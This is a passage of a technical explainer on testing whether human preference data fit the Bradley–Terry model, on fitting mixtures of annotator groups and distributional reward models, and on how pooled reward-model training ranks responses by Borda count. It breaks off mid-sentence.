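A test can gain power by combining many items. Mixing pushes some products of odds above 1 and others below, so averaging them can cancel out the effect. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) adds up squared deviations instead. Its test takes *n* items, which could be responses, chatbots or sports teams, and *k* comparisons of each pair. The null hypothesis is that some set of scores gives every pair's win probability through the Bradley–Terry formula.

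The test first estimates how strong each item is. Imagine a walker who stands on one item, picks an opponent at random and moves to it if the opponent won a randomly chosen comparison between the two. Under Bradley–Terry, the share of time π<sub>*i*</sub> that the walker spends on item *i* is proportional to *e* raised to that item's score. If *p<sub>ij</sub>* is the chance that *j* beats *i*, it should equal π<sub>*j*</sub>/(π<sub>*i*</sub> + π<sub>*j*</sub>). The test statistic *T* estimates

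$$D^2 = \sum_{i \neq j} \big((\pi_i+\pi_j)\,p_{ij} - \pi_j\big)^2$$

which is zero if Bradley–Terry holds and positive otherwise. Simply squaring the observed win rates would count sampling noise as misfit. Makur and Singh avoid this by estimating *p<sub>ij</sub>*² as the share of pairs of comparisons in which *j* won both. This requires at least two comparisons between the same two items.

They find the cutoff for *T* by permutation. Suppose the data contain a cycle in which B beat A, C beat B and A beat C. They replace it with the reverse cycle, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Under the null hypothesis, the odds multiply to 1, so both cycles are equally likely and the altered data are as plausible as the originals. They reverse many cycles, recalculate *T*, and repeat this to see how much *T* varies under the null hypothesis. They reject Bradley–Terry if the original *T* is above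 the 95th percentile.

Makur and Singh also prove how small a departure from the Bradley–Terry model the test can detect. They measure the departure by ε, roughly the typical gap between the true win probabilities and those of the closest Bradley–Terry model. With *n* items and *k* comparisons per pair, the smallest detectable ε is of order 1/√(*nk*), and no test can improve on that rate when every pair of items is compared. Quadrupling either *n* or *k* therefore halves the smallest detectable gap. With 100 items and four comparisons per pair, 1/√(*nk*) is 0.05, or five percentage points, though the true limit is some unknown multiple of this. By contrast, a single win rate estimated from four comparisons has a standard error of about 25 points. The detection guarantee requires that the comparisons form a well-connected set and that no item is nearly certain to beat another.

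They applied the test to cricket and American football. For eight cricket teams between 1999 and 2017, *T* exceeded the cutoff in most of the periods they tried, which they attribute partly to home advantage. For 15 American football teams between 2001 and 2016, the Bradley–Terry model fitted short periods much better than long ones, probably because the teams' strengths changed.

Both explanations have counterparts in preference data. An annotator who favours whichever response comes first gives it a kind of home advantage. Researchers would need to combine the two presentation orders to avoid counting this bias as misfit. The football result is closer to mixed preferences, because pooling many seasons combines several sets of scores, each of which may follow Bradley–Terry.

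### Finding the items responsible

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, developed tests that can focus on part of the data. They mainly consider comparisons that record a margin, such as how much better one item was than another. If the items have consistent scores, the average margins of A over B, B over C and C over A should add up to zero. This is the odds test with addition in place of multiplication. Their basic statistic compares every average margin with the difference between the two items' fitted scores:

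$$R = \sum_{(i,j)} n_{ij}\big(\bar{Y}_{ij} - (\hat\mu_i - \hat\mu_j)\big)^2$$

Here *n<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of comparisons between items *i* and *j*, *Ȳ<sub>ij</sub>* is their average margin, and the μ̂s are the fitted scores. If the comparisons form a chain or a tree, with no closed loops, scores can fit every average margin perfectly. *R* is then always zero, so we cannot use the data to detect any misfit.

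A 1940 test by Kendall and Smith counts the cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, but it ignores the size of each win. In a simulation with 30 items and ten comparisons per pair, it detected a small inconsistency 7.8% of the time, while *R* detected it 81.8% of the time.

When some pairs have far more comparisons than others, Singh and Davidov can restrict the sum to the well-measured pairs. In one simulation, this raised the detection rate from 10.7% to 67.8%. With only one comparison per pair, researchers must name a small set of suspect items in advance, because the test cannot find them. The test then uses the other items to estimate the noise level and checks whether the suspect items fit worse than noise would explain.

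Singh and Davidov rejected the hypothesis of consistent scores in all nine NBA seasons they examined, though only narrowly in 2023–24 (*p* = 0.045). They identified 12 of the 30 teams as involved in cycles that season. A team identified in one season had a 51% chance of being identified again in the next, compared with 39% for other teams. This pattern is weak, and the identifications are doubtful because NBA teams play each other only a few times a season, so cycles would be common by chance even if every team had a fixed strength.

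For preference data, this method could at most identify responses whose win rates don't fit together, not the people who caused the misfit. Singh and Davidov sketch a version for binary choices but describe more powerful tests for such data as an open problem.

### Fitting several scoring rules at once

Instead of only testing one rule, researchers can fit several and see whether they describe the labels better. The usual method is expectation–maximisation (EM), which Chidambaram and colleagues adapted to train a separate language model for each group. It starts with a guess at the *K* groups' scoring rules and sizes, then alternates between two steps. In the first, it calculates the probability that each annotator *a* belongs to each group *k*:

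$$\gamma_{ak} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_{i \in a} P_k(\text{label}_i)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \eta_l \prod_{i \in a} P_l(\text{label}_i)}$$

Here η<sub>*k*</sub> is the group's share of annotators, and *P<sub>k</sub>* is the probability of a label under the group's rule. The second step refits each group's rule to all the labels, weighting each annotator's labels by γ<sub>*ak*</sub>, and sets the group's share to the average of these weights. The two steps repeat until the results stop changing.

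Suppose there are two equally large groups, and the first chooses the longer response 80% of the time while the second does so 30% of the time. After an annotator chooses one longer response, the probability that they belong to the first group is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. After five longer responses in a row, it is 99%. Without annotator identities, the method treats every label as coming from a different person, so the probability stays at 73% for each of those five choices.

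*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) describes a version that assigns each preference pair to a group separately and can let the groups' shares depend on the prompt. Such groups might separate kinds of prompts rather than people, with one rule for coding questions and another for requests for advice. A group with no preferences might also collect the labels that people gave while distracted.

EM can also converge to a poor solution. If all the groups start with the same rule, every annotator's weights equal the group shares, every rule gets the same update, and the groups never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by starting from the result of a simpler clustering method, but acknowledge that the final fit still depends on the starting point. Running EM from many starting points and keeping the fit with the highest likelihood helps.

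*The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses hard assignment, which puts each person entirely in the group that fits them best. This can make groups look more distinct than they are. Suppose everyone has the same 40% chance of choosing paragraphs over a list, and each person makes 20 choices. Splitting people into those who happened to choose paragraphs more often and those who chose them less often would still produce two groups whose average number of paragraph choices differs by about 3.5.

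In a more realistic test, Chidambaram and colleagues used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to simulate 1,500 people, with 32 questions each. The models trained with EM predicted choices with an average accuracy of 73.5% across the four countries, compared with 73.0% for one model trained on everybody. For each country, the researchers used whichever EM model did best on the evaluation data, which favours having several models. Training with the true country labels gave 74.0%, so separating the groups could improve accuracy only slightly in this setting.

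### Choosing the number of groups

Adding a group cannot worsen the best possible fit to the training labels, so researchers need another way to decide how many groups to use. Chidambaram and colleagues treat this number, *K*, as a setting to tune. One common approach is to fit models with one, two, three or more groups and choose the one that gives held-out labels the highest probability. Another is to use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes every extra parameter. With 10,000 labels, each parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by about 4.6. A second group with ten feature weights and a share of the population adds 11 parameters, so it would need to raise the log-likelihood by more than 50. BIC suits small regressions much better than neural networks, whose flexibility is hard to judge from the number of parameters.

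Neither method shows that the chosen number of groups exists. If people's tastes vary along a continuous range, two groups may be the best approximation in a small dataset and six in a large one. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that preferences probably lie on a spectrum. A model with several Bradley–Terry groups can also fit the choices of one person who doesn't follow Bradley–Terry.

The usual likelihood-ratio test doesn't work here either. Its chi-squared cutoff assumes that under the null hypothesis every parameter has one true value, away from the edge of its range. But if there is really only one group, either the second group's share could be zero, so that its scores could be anything, or both groups could have identical scores, so that their shares could be anything.

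Fitting a second group therefore means searching every possible set of scores for the one that best matches the noise. The correction for a random slope's spread doesn't solve this, because it accounts for a parameter at the edge of its range but not for other parameters that stop having any effect.

Simulation gives a more reliable cutoff. Researchers fit a single rule, use it to generate new labels for the same pairs, and fit a one-group model and a two-group model to the simulated labels. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how much adding a second group improves the fit when the labels come from only one. If the improvement in the real data is larger than in 95% of the simulations, researchers can reject a single Bradley–Terry rule. They still can't conclude that there are two kinds of people, for the same reasons as in the odds test.

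### Chat responses and chatbot rankings

These tests are hard to run on ordinary chat data because annotators compare most responses only once. In HH-RLHF, each pair of responses follows its own conversation, so the data contains almost no repeated comparisons or closed loops (A compared with B, B with C, and C with A). A reward model that could give any score to any response could therefore fit every label by scoring the winner higher, even if the annotators had completely different tastes.

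A real reward model can't do this so freely because it has to give similar texts similar scores. Researchers could test whether a weighted sum of features such as length, formatting and refusals fits the labels. But a poor fit might only mean that they left out a feature, or that the effect of refusing depends on the prompt. The result would depend more on how the researchers described the text than on who labelled it.

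Projects that collect several responses to each prompt are more promising. OASST1's volunteers ranked multiple replies, and their individual rankings together would contain the cycles that the merged rankings have lost. But one person's ranking never contains a cycle, so the comparisons within it are not independent. Reversing cycles as Makur and Singh do would therefore give the wrong cutoff, and researchers would have to resample whole rankings instead. Community Alignment is also promising because many people judged the same four answers to some of its prompts. Choices among more than two options can also reveal opposite preferences that would cancel out in pairwise comparisons.

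The tests are easiest to run on a chatbot leaderboard such as LMArena, where the chatbots would be the items. With 30 chatbots and 500 votes on each pair, 1/√(*nk*) is 0.008, so the test could detect typical gaps of around a percentage point. It would probably reject Bradley–Terry, since hardly any real data fit a simple formula that closely, and the size of the misfit would be more informative than the rejection. Makur and Singh applied their tests only to sport, as did Singh and Davidov.

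A large misfit on a leaderboard could come from differences between prompts rather than between voters. Suppose one person judges three chatbots and scores them 3, 1 and 0 on coding but 0, 3 and 1 on poetry. If half the prompts are about coding and half about poetry, the odds multiply to 2.29, as they did for two groups of people with different tastes. Testing each topic separately would remove this cause, but finding out whether the voters differ would still require a record of who cast each vote.

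## Estimating hidden variation with distributional reward models

An ordinary reward model gives each response one score. A distributional reward model gives it a range of scores, which should be wide if people judge the response by different rules and narrow if they agree about it. Developers could then look for mixed preferences without knowing who gave each label or which project it came from. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proposed a way to train such a model on ordinary preference pairs.

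### From one score to a distribution

In the mean-and-variance version, the model outputs two numbers for response A, a mean μ<sub>A</sub> and a standard deviation σ<sub>A</sub>, which describe a normal distribution of scores. The predicted chance that A beats B is the chance that a score drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn independently from B's. If the annotator chose A, the loss is

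$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. If A's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that A wins 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 3, it predicts 59%.

A smaller gap between the means could also produce a prediction of 59%, so one pair is not enough to tell whether a response is divisive or just similar to the other one. Comparisons with more responses can help, because a mediocre response beats nearly every bad one and loses to nearly every good one, while a response that half of people love and half hate wins about half the time against either kind.

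The categorical version gives each response probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. Its loss is

$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} p_i(A)\,p_j(B)\,w_{ij}$$

where *w<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if A's score is higher, 0 if it is lower and ½ if they are equal. This version can represent a love-it-or-hate-it response directly, with half the probability at each end, whereas a normal distribution has only one peak.

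To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues borrow *r*² from regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(a)]}$$

Here *a* is a randomly chosen response together with its prompt. If the means have a variance of 4 and the distributions have an average variance of 1, *r*² is 0.8. The prompt and response then account for 80% of the variation in scores, and the method attributes the other 20% to hidden context.

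### A test where the hidden context is known

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data, in which the alternatives are numbers between 0 and 1. An alternative below 0.8 is worth its number, and one at 0.8 or above is worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss. So 0.5 always beats 0.1 and always loses to 0.7, while 0.9 beats each of these three half the time. The model correctly gave alternatives above 0.8 a high variance.

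Estimating hidden variation is easier here than in a chat dataset, because the training data compare every alternative with many others and the coin is the only source of inconsistency. The test also cannot show that high variance means people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that the coin could stand for irrational choices as well as an unobserved variable.

### Explained variance on HH-RLHF

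They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, where the hidden context is whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

| Version of the model | *r*² on Helpful | *r*² on Harmless | *r*² on both combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean-and-variance | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Categorical | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, *r*² is lowest for the combined data, as expected if pooling the two objectives adds hidden variation. But *r*² values are comparable only within a row. A value of 0.53 comes from mixed instructions in one row and from a single instruction in the other. The categorical scores have a fixed range, and that version's training loss includes a small bonus for spreading probability over more of the ten scores, which widens the distributions and lowers *r*². A fixed *r*² cutoff therefore can't determine whether a dataset is mixed.

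The combined data also differ from HH-RLHF as Anthropic released it. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models on the original labels, the models scored responses to harmful requests by harmlessness and responses to other requests by helpfulness. The prompt therefore largely revealed which objective applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite objective. The 0.53 shows that the method can respond to a conflict that the prompt doesn't reveal, but it doesn't measure how mixed HH-RLHF is.

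Some of the fall in *r*² may also come from differences between GPT-3.5, which did the relabelling, and the original human annotators. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the annotators, it agreed with their labels only 63% of the time. The single-objective models were also trained on their data twice and the combined model once, which kept the number of training steps similar. Seeing the same pairs again can make a model more confident and so might raise *r*².

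The *r*² figures have no uncertainty intervals or null distribution, so it is hard to judge how large a fall would be surprising. In the mean-and-variance version, *r*² differs by 0.12 between Helpful and Harmless, although neither mixes the two objectives. To estimate a null distribution, researchers could simulate labels from a single-score reward model, much as in the test for a second group of annotators, and measure how much *r*² varies.

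### The effect of varied prompts

Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, but *r*² also depends on how scores differ between prompts, which their choices do not determine. Suppose every prompt has two responses with mean scores of 1 and −1, and every score has a standard deviation of 1, so *r*² is 0.5. Adding two points to both responses for half of the prompts and subtracting two points from both for the other half changes no predicted preference, but it raises the variance of the means from 1 to 5 and *r*² to 0.83.

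This probably affects the reported values a great deal. If we remove the differences between prompts, and the standard deviations are similar from pair to pair, then for two responses per prompt

$$r^2_{\text{within}} = \frac{z^2}{z^2+2}$$

where *z* is the typical size of the number inside Φ in the loss. A typical prediction of 70% gives a *z* of 0.52 and an *r*² of only 0.12. To reach 0.89 without any differences between prompts, *z* would have to be about 4, which means that the model would be more than 99.99% sure of a typical choice. Yet the standard reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on Helpful ranked only 72.6% of Helpful test pairs correctly. Most of the variation in the means was therefore probably between prompts. A fall in *r*² after pooling could partly reflect a change in how the model scores different kinds of prompt.

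The within-prompt version would remove this problem, but it depends only on how confidently the model predicts each choice, so one careless annotator would lower it, just as two annotators with opposite tastes would.

### Finding the pairs that divide annotators

A more direct test is whether the model predicts disagreement on pairs that several people have labelled. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, training models based on Llama 3 8B and testing them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random pair on which annotators diverged significantly gets a higher disagreement score than a random pair on which they did not. Guessing would give 0.5.

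For ordinary reward models, they treated a small reward difference as a sign of disagreement. For mean-and-variance models, they used

$$|\mu_A-\mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A+\sigma_B)$$

where a low value indicates disagreement, and they tuned λ on another 500 pairs. The AUROC for these models therefore reflects the gap between the means as well as the estimated variance. In the table, accuracy is the share of individual labels that the model predicts correctly.

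| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-and-variance, original loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, modified loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-way classifier | not applicable | not applicable | 65.9% | 0.648 |

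The ordinary models have AUROCs below 0.5. One likely reason is that a small reward difference also occurs when everyone agrees that two responses are equally good. But an AUROC below 0.5 can still be informative. Nemotron, a large public reward model that Zhang and colleagues also tested on MultiPref, scored 0.400. Treating large rather than small reward differences as the sign of disagreement would have given it 0.600, close to the best result on that dataset.

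The differences between models are also uncertain. With 500 test pairs, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, depending on how many of the pairs diverge. On MultiPref, the original loss scores 0.549, which is within two standard errors of 0.5, the score for guessing. On HelpSteer2, the modified loss scores only 0.009 higher than the original. The classifier scores 0.648, at least four standard errors above 0.5.

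The test of the original loss may also have been unfair. A mean-and-variance model can give every response the same variance and behave almost like a Bradley–Terry model, so an accuracy of 53% suggests that training went badly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* trained both types on MultiPref and got similar accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark, 73.2% for the mean-and-variance model and 71.7% for Bradley–Terry. Better training might have narrowed the gap between the original and modified losses.

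### Ties, strong preferences and correlated scores

The original loss uses only which response won, so it ignores ties and treats slight and significant preferences alike. Zhang and colleagues changed it to use all five possible labels. A score difference below 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. They train the model to match the share of annotators who gave each label, using KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

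Suppose two responses have the same mean score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts ties 68% of the time and significant preferences less than 1% of the time. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts ties 13% of the time and significant preferences 62% of the time, split equally between the responses. Under the original loss, the model would predict an even split in both cases, so it could not learn from the labels which standard deviation was correct.

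The fixed cutoffs also give the scores a scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that with binary choices alone, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number changes no prediction. With fixed cutoffs, doubling every mean and standard deviation would change the predicted number of ties.

Zhang and colleagues also allow the two scores to be correlated during training, since the same annotator judges both responses and will tend to give similar ones similar scores. The variance of the difference becomes

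$$\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where ρ is the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant tuned on separate data. If everyone calls two long answers equally good, the model can still give each answer a high variance, as it should if people differ about long answers in general. Zhang and colleagues tested all these changes together, so we don't know how much each one helped.

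The five-way classifier needs individual ratings from 1 to 5, which HelpSteer2 has and MultiPref lacks. It predicts how many annotators will give each rating, and its disagreement score is the probability of a 1 multiplied by the probability of a 5. Zhang and colleagues applied it to WildBench, a benchmark of real users' prompts, and read the 50 prompts it marked as most divisive. Some chatbots had complied and others had refused on 21 of these prompts, and eight prompts were underspecified. Counting both kinds of prompt in a random sample of 50 would show how much of this result was due to the classifier's selection.

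### Comparing predicted distributions with repeated ratings

An AUROC shows whether a model puts pairs in roughly the right order, but the model's predicted distribution could still have the wrong width or shape. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares whole predicted distributions with repeated human ratings. Its model starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into scores for a response. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 sets of scores, whose distribution can have any number of peaks.

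They tested it on HelpSteer2, where several people rated each response from 0 to 4. They measured Wasserstein distance, which is how many rating points probability has to move, on average, to turn the predicted distribution into the observed one. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.804, compared with 1.030 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution of ratings for every response. For correctness, it was 0.846 compared with 1.019, but the baseline did better on the two other measures they used.

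A fixed distribution is a weak baseline because it predicts the same ratings for good and bad responses. A model could beat it by predicting each response's average rating well, without identifying which responses divide people. A better baseline would predict a separate mean for each response but use the same variance for all of them.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the predicted distributions had several peaks more often when people disagreed. They did for 37.6% of responses whose helpfulness ratings were at most one point apart, 55.5% of those with ratings at least two points apart, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. Several peaks were therefore common even when the ratings were close. About 43% of the responses they analysed had ratings at least two points apart, and seeing several peaks would raise the chance of such a gap only to about 53%.

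*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports similarly modest success outside preference data. On three datasets, predicted variance had a rank correlation of about 0.3 to 0.45 with the variance of people's ratings. The models predicted mid-range variance for most items and rarely predicted zero, even when annotators agreed. Predicting the full distribution of ratings often worked better than predicting the variance directly, which the paper attributes to direct prediction overfitting the noise.

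These tests also gave the models more information than the original method uses. Wang and colleagues compared one model with human ratings, but they had trained that model on explicit scores for qualities such as helpfulness. They trained another version on preference pairs, but gave it artificial target scores a fixed distance apart. That version's accuracy on benchmarks does not show whether its distributions match human disagreement.

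### What the variance contains

Even when a model correctly predicts disagreement, the disagreement may come from label noise or ambiguous prompts instead of different preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues count noisy decisions as hidden context, so their method is meant to respond to that noise.

A high variance can also mean that the reward model cannot distinguish the better response from the worse one. Suppose every annotator prefers the correct one of two proofs, but the model cannot check proofs. It then cannot predict the labels, and a high variance lowers its loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend the variance to exclude uncertainty due to limited data, but the loss does not separate this uncertainty from variation in preferences. Wang and colleagues used their model to choose among candidate answers to mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 50.8% on all the problems to 57.0%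 when they left out the 30% where the top two answers' score distributions made the choice least certain. Each answer was either right or wrong, so the uncertainty was about correctness rather than taste.

Extra information about each response can separate its mean from its variance. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* adds two yes-or-no labels, one for whether a response exceeds a low standard of quality and one for whether it exceeds a high standard. If the standards are −1 and 1, and the response passes them with probabilities of 84% and 16%, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the probabilities are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

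In the paper's experiments, adding these labels weakened the strong correlation between estimated means and standard deviations on HelpSteer2. But the labels came from other reward models and AI judges, whose scores cannot measure how much people disagree about a response. Part of the estimated variance may therefore reflect how hard those scores are to predict. Asking several people whether each response passes the two standards would avoid this problem, but their answers could still vary because of noise.

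Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove a more general limit. Without information about annotators, no method that works by minimising an average loss over the data can reliably estimate how much reward differences vary between people, even with unlimited labels. They also prove that it is enough to know which labels came from the same person, with as few as two labels each. Let *J* be the chance that a random person would choose A both times if asked twice about the same pair, and *p* the overall chance of choosing A. The variance between people in the chance of choosing A is then

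$$J - p^2$$

This variance is half the gap between within-person and between-person agreement that repeat labelling measures. Shirali and colleagues divide it by the squared slope of the logistic function to approximate the variance in reward differences.

The researchers train a model of *J* on pairs of different questions answered by the same person, then use it to predict *J* for two identical questions, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. This prediction could be poor if the training data contains few similar questions. They tried the estimate only on a simulated population with three types of user, but PRISM and Community Alignment have the annotator identifiers needed to try it on real preferences.

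## What mixing does to a reward model trained on the pool

A reward model trained on pooled data gives each response one score, so it turns the annotators' conflicting choices into a single ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their average win rate, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Win rates don't directly reflect how much each person gains or loses, so the top-ranked response can be worse for people on average than a lower-ranked one.

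### Ranking by average win rate

Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers response *a* to response *b*. If there are *m* possible responses, the Borda count of *a* is

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

where a response's comparison with itself counts as ½. The theorem states that the trained model scores *a* above *b* exactly when *a* has the higher Borda count. It assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any response any score.

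The proof rests on a property of the loss. At its minimum, no change to a single score can reduce it further, which requires

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

for every response *a*. The predicted average win rate of each response therefore equals its actual average win rate. Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate, so responses that win more often must have higher scores. If all the labels follow one Bradley–Terry rule, the predictions are also right for each pair, and the Borda count gives the same order as the rule. With mixed preferences, the averages match but individual pairs may not.

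In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks them above a rival. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five voters. Two rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though most voters rank blue first.

Voters can also gain by lying. If two of blue's supporters claim to prefer green to red, red drops to 5 points and blue wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

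*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that training does follow the majority if each pair has only one labeller. This can be consistent with the theorem, because one label per pair makes every recorded win rate 0% or 100%. But the "majority" on each pair is then one person's choice.

### A majority with little at stake

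Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that including this information costs 80% of users 1 unit of value and gives the other 20% a gain of 10. The average gain is

$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 10 = 1.2$$

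If everyone chooses the response that is better for them, the one with the grant information wins 20% of its comparisons with an otherwise identical response that lacks it. The pooled model scores it 1.39 points lower. Raising the low-income students' gain from 10 to 1,000 would not change either number, because each of them still casts one vote.

The result also holds when people choose imperfectly, as in the Bradley–Terry model. High-income users then choose the grant information 27% of the time, and low-income users almost always choose it. The grant information wins 41.5% of comparisons overall and still gets the lower score. A language model trained on these scores would learn to leave the information out, and a system that generates several responses and shows the highest-scoring one would have the same problem. A prompt that mentioned the family's income could solve the problem, because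 the income would no longer be hidden context.

The pooled ranking can differ from the ranking by average value even when most people agree with the latter. In another of the paper's examples, 60% of people value response A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Response B is valued at 3 by 90% of people and at 1 by the rest, and everyone values response C at 2. A has the highest average value and beats each of the others 60% of the time. But B beats C 90% of the time, which gives B a Borda count of 0.60, above A's 0.57.

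However, maximising average value isn't always the better policy. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### How the choice of responses affects the ranking

The Borda count also depends on which other responses the developers put in the dataset. Shirali and colleagues show this with two equal-sized groups and three responses.

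| | Reward for group A | Reward for group B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First response | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second response | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third response | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The second response beats the first 50.2% of the time, but the first wins more often against the third (57% compared with 52%). More comparisons with the third response therefore help the first. If the first two responses are equally common in the data, raising the third's share from 2% to 4% moves the first above the second in the reward model's ranking, even with unlimited labels.

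The example is deliberately close, and such a small change would not alter most rankings. In a more realistic test, the researchers used a Pew survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. They estimated how much three political groups favoured each of the four answers. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between the answers changed which one had the highest Borda count.

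Pooling can also favour compromises. In another example from the paper, a third of readers value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third have the reverse preferences, and the rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Medium summaries have the lowest average value but win 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, so the pooled model ranks them first. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion", but a developer might reasonably prefer this ranking because only medium summaries have some value for every group.

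### When pooling recovers the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the pooled model ranks responses by average value if people's deviations from that average meet three conditions. A person's deviation is their value for a response minus the population average for that response. The deviations must be independent from one response to the next, they must have the same distribution for every response, and small deviations must be possible. Independent, normally distributed deviations with equal variance meet these conditions.

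Random slips are more likely than lasting differences in taste to meet these conditions. Someone who likes short answers will tend to rate all of them higher than the average rater does, so their deviations are not independent. The Pell Grant example breaks the equal-distribution condition, because the grant information matters a great deal to a few people and other content doesn't. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so pooling can still give the right order when they fail.

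Comparisons alone are not always enough to determine which response is better on average. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half of the population and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. If B's values were instead 1 and −3, its average would be −1, and A would be better. Half of the people choose B in both cases, so the labels are the same, and no training method that uses only these labels can rank the responses correctly in both cases.

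### How bad the chosen response can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much pooling can reduce average value. They define distortion as the average value of the best available response divided by the average value of the response a method chooses, taken for the population where this ratio is largest. Each person has values between 0 and 1 and follows their own Bradley–Terry model, with rewards equal to β times those values. The largest possible reward difference between two responses is therefore β.

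Their formulas give the following bounds. The middle column is the lowest distortion any method can guarantee with one comparison per person and many possible responses. The last column is an upper bound on the distortion from pooled Bradley–Terry training.

| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Ceiling for pooled training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
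| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The middle column is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

and the last column is its square. For large β, the worst case for pooled training is at least about β itself.

A rescaled Pell Grant example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β is 5 and the grant information has a value of 1 for 20% of users and 0 for the rest. Every other response has a value of 0.1 for the 80% and 0 for the 20%. The grant information has an average value of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for any other response. But the 20% choose it 99.3% of the time and the 80% choose it 37.8% of the time, so it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. If the minority were very slightly smaller, every response would win exactly half, and nobody could tell from the labels which one had the highest average value.

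The losses can be much larger when developers limit how far the language model may drift from its original behaviour, as they normally do. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Suppose β is 10, and two people in 10,000 value response B at 1 and the other responses at 0. Everyone else values A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1. B then beats C slightly more often than A does, so if nearly all comparisons involve C, the pooled model scores B above A. If the original language model almost never writes C, the training limit may leave only A and B as options. The tuned model will then write B, even though people value A about 500 times as much on average.

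This is a constructed worst case, not an estimate for a real dataset. The win rates against C are about 0.02%, so measuring the difference would take a very large number of labels. The researchers also show that an alternative method, Nash learning from human feedback, never does worse than the middle column of the table. This method searches for a language model whose responses win at least half of their comparisons with those of any other permitted model.

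The theory also applies to chatbot leaderboards. LMArena fits a single Bradley–Terry model to votes from people with different tastes and tasks, so its top chatbot may be less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. Gölz and colleagues are particularly concerned that LMArena shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often, because the ranking depends on which pairs people compare.

### Asking each person more than once

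Repeated comparisons can help because they reveal how strong a person's preference is. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, use the fact that if a person chooses a response with probability *p*, the reward difference is

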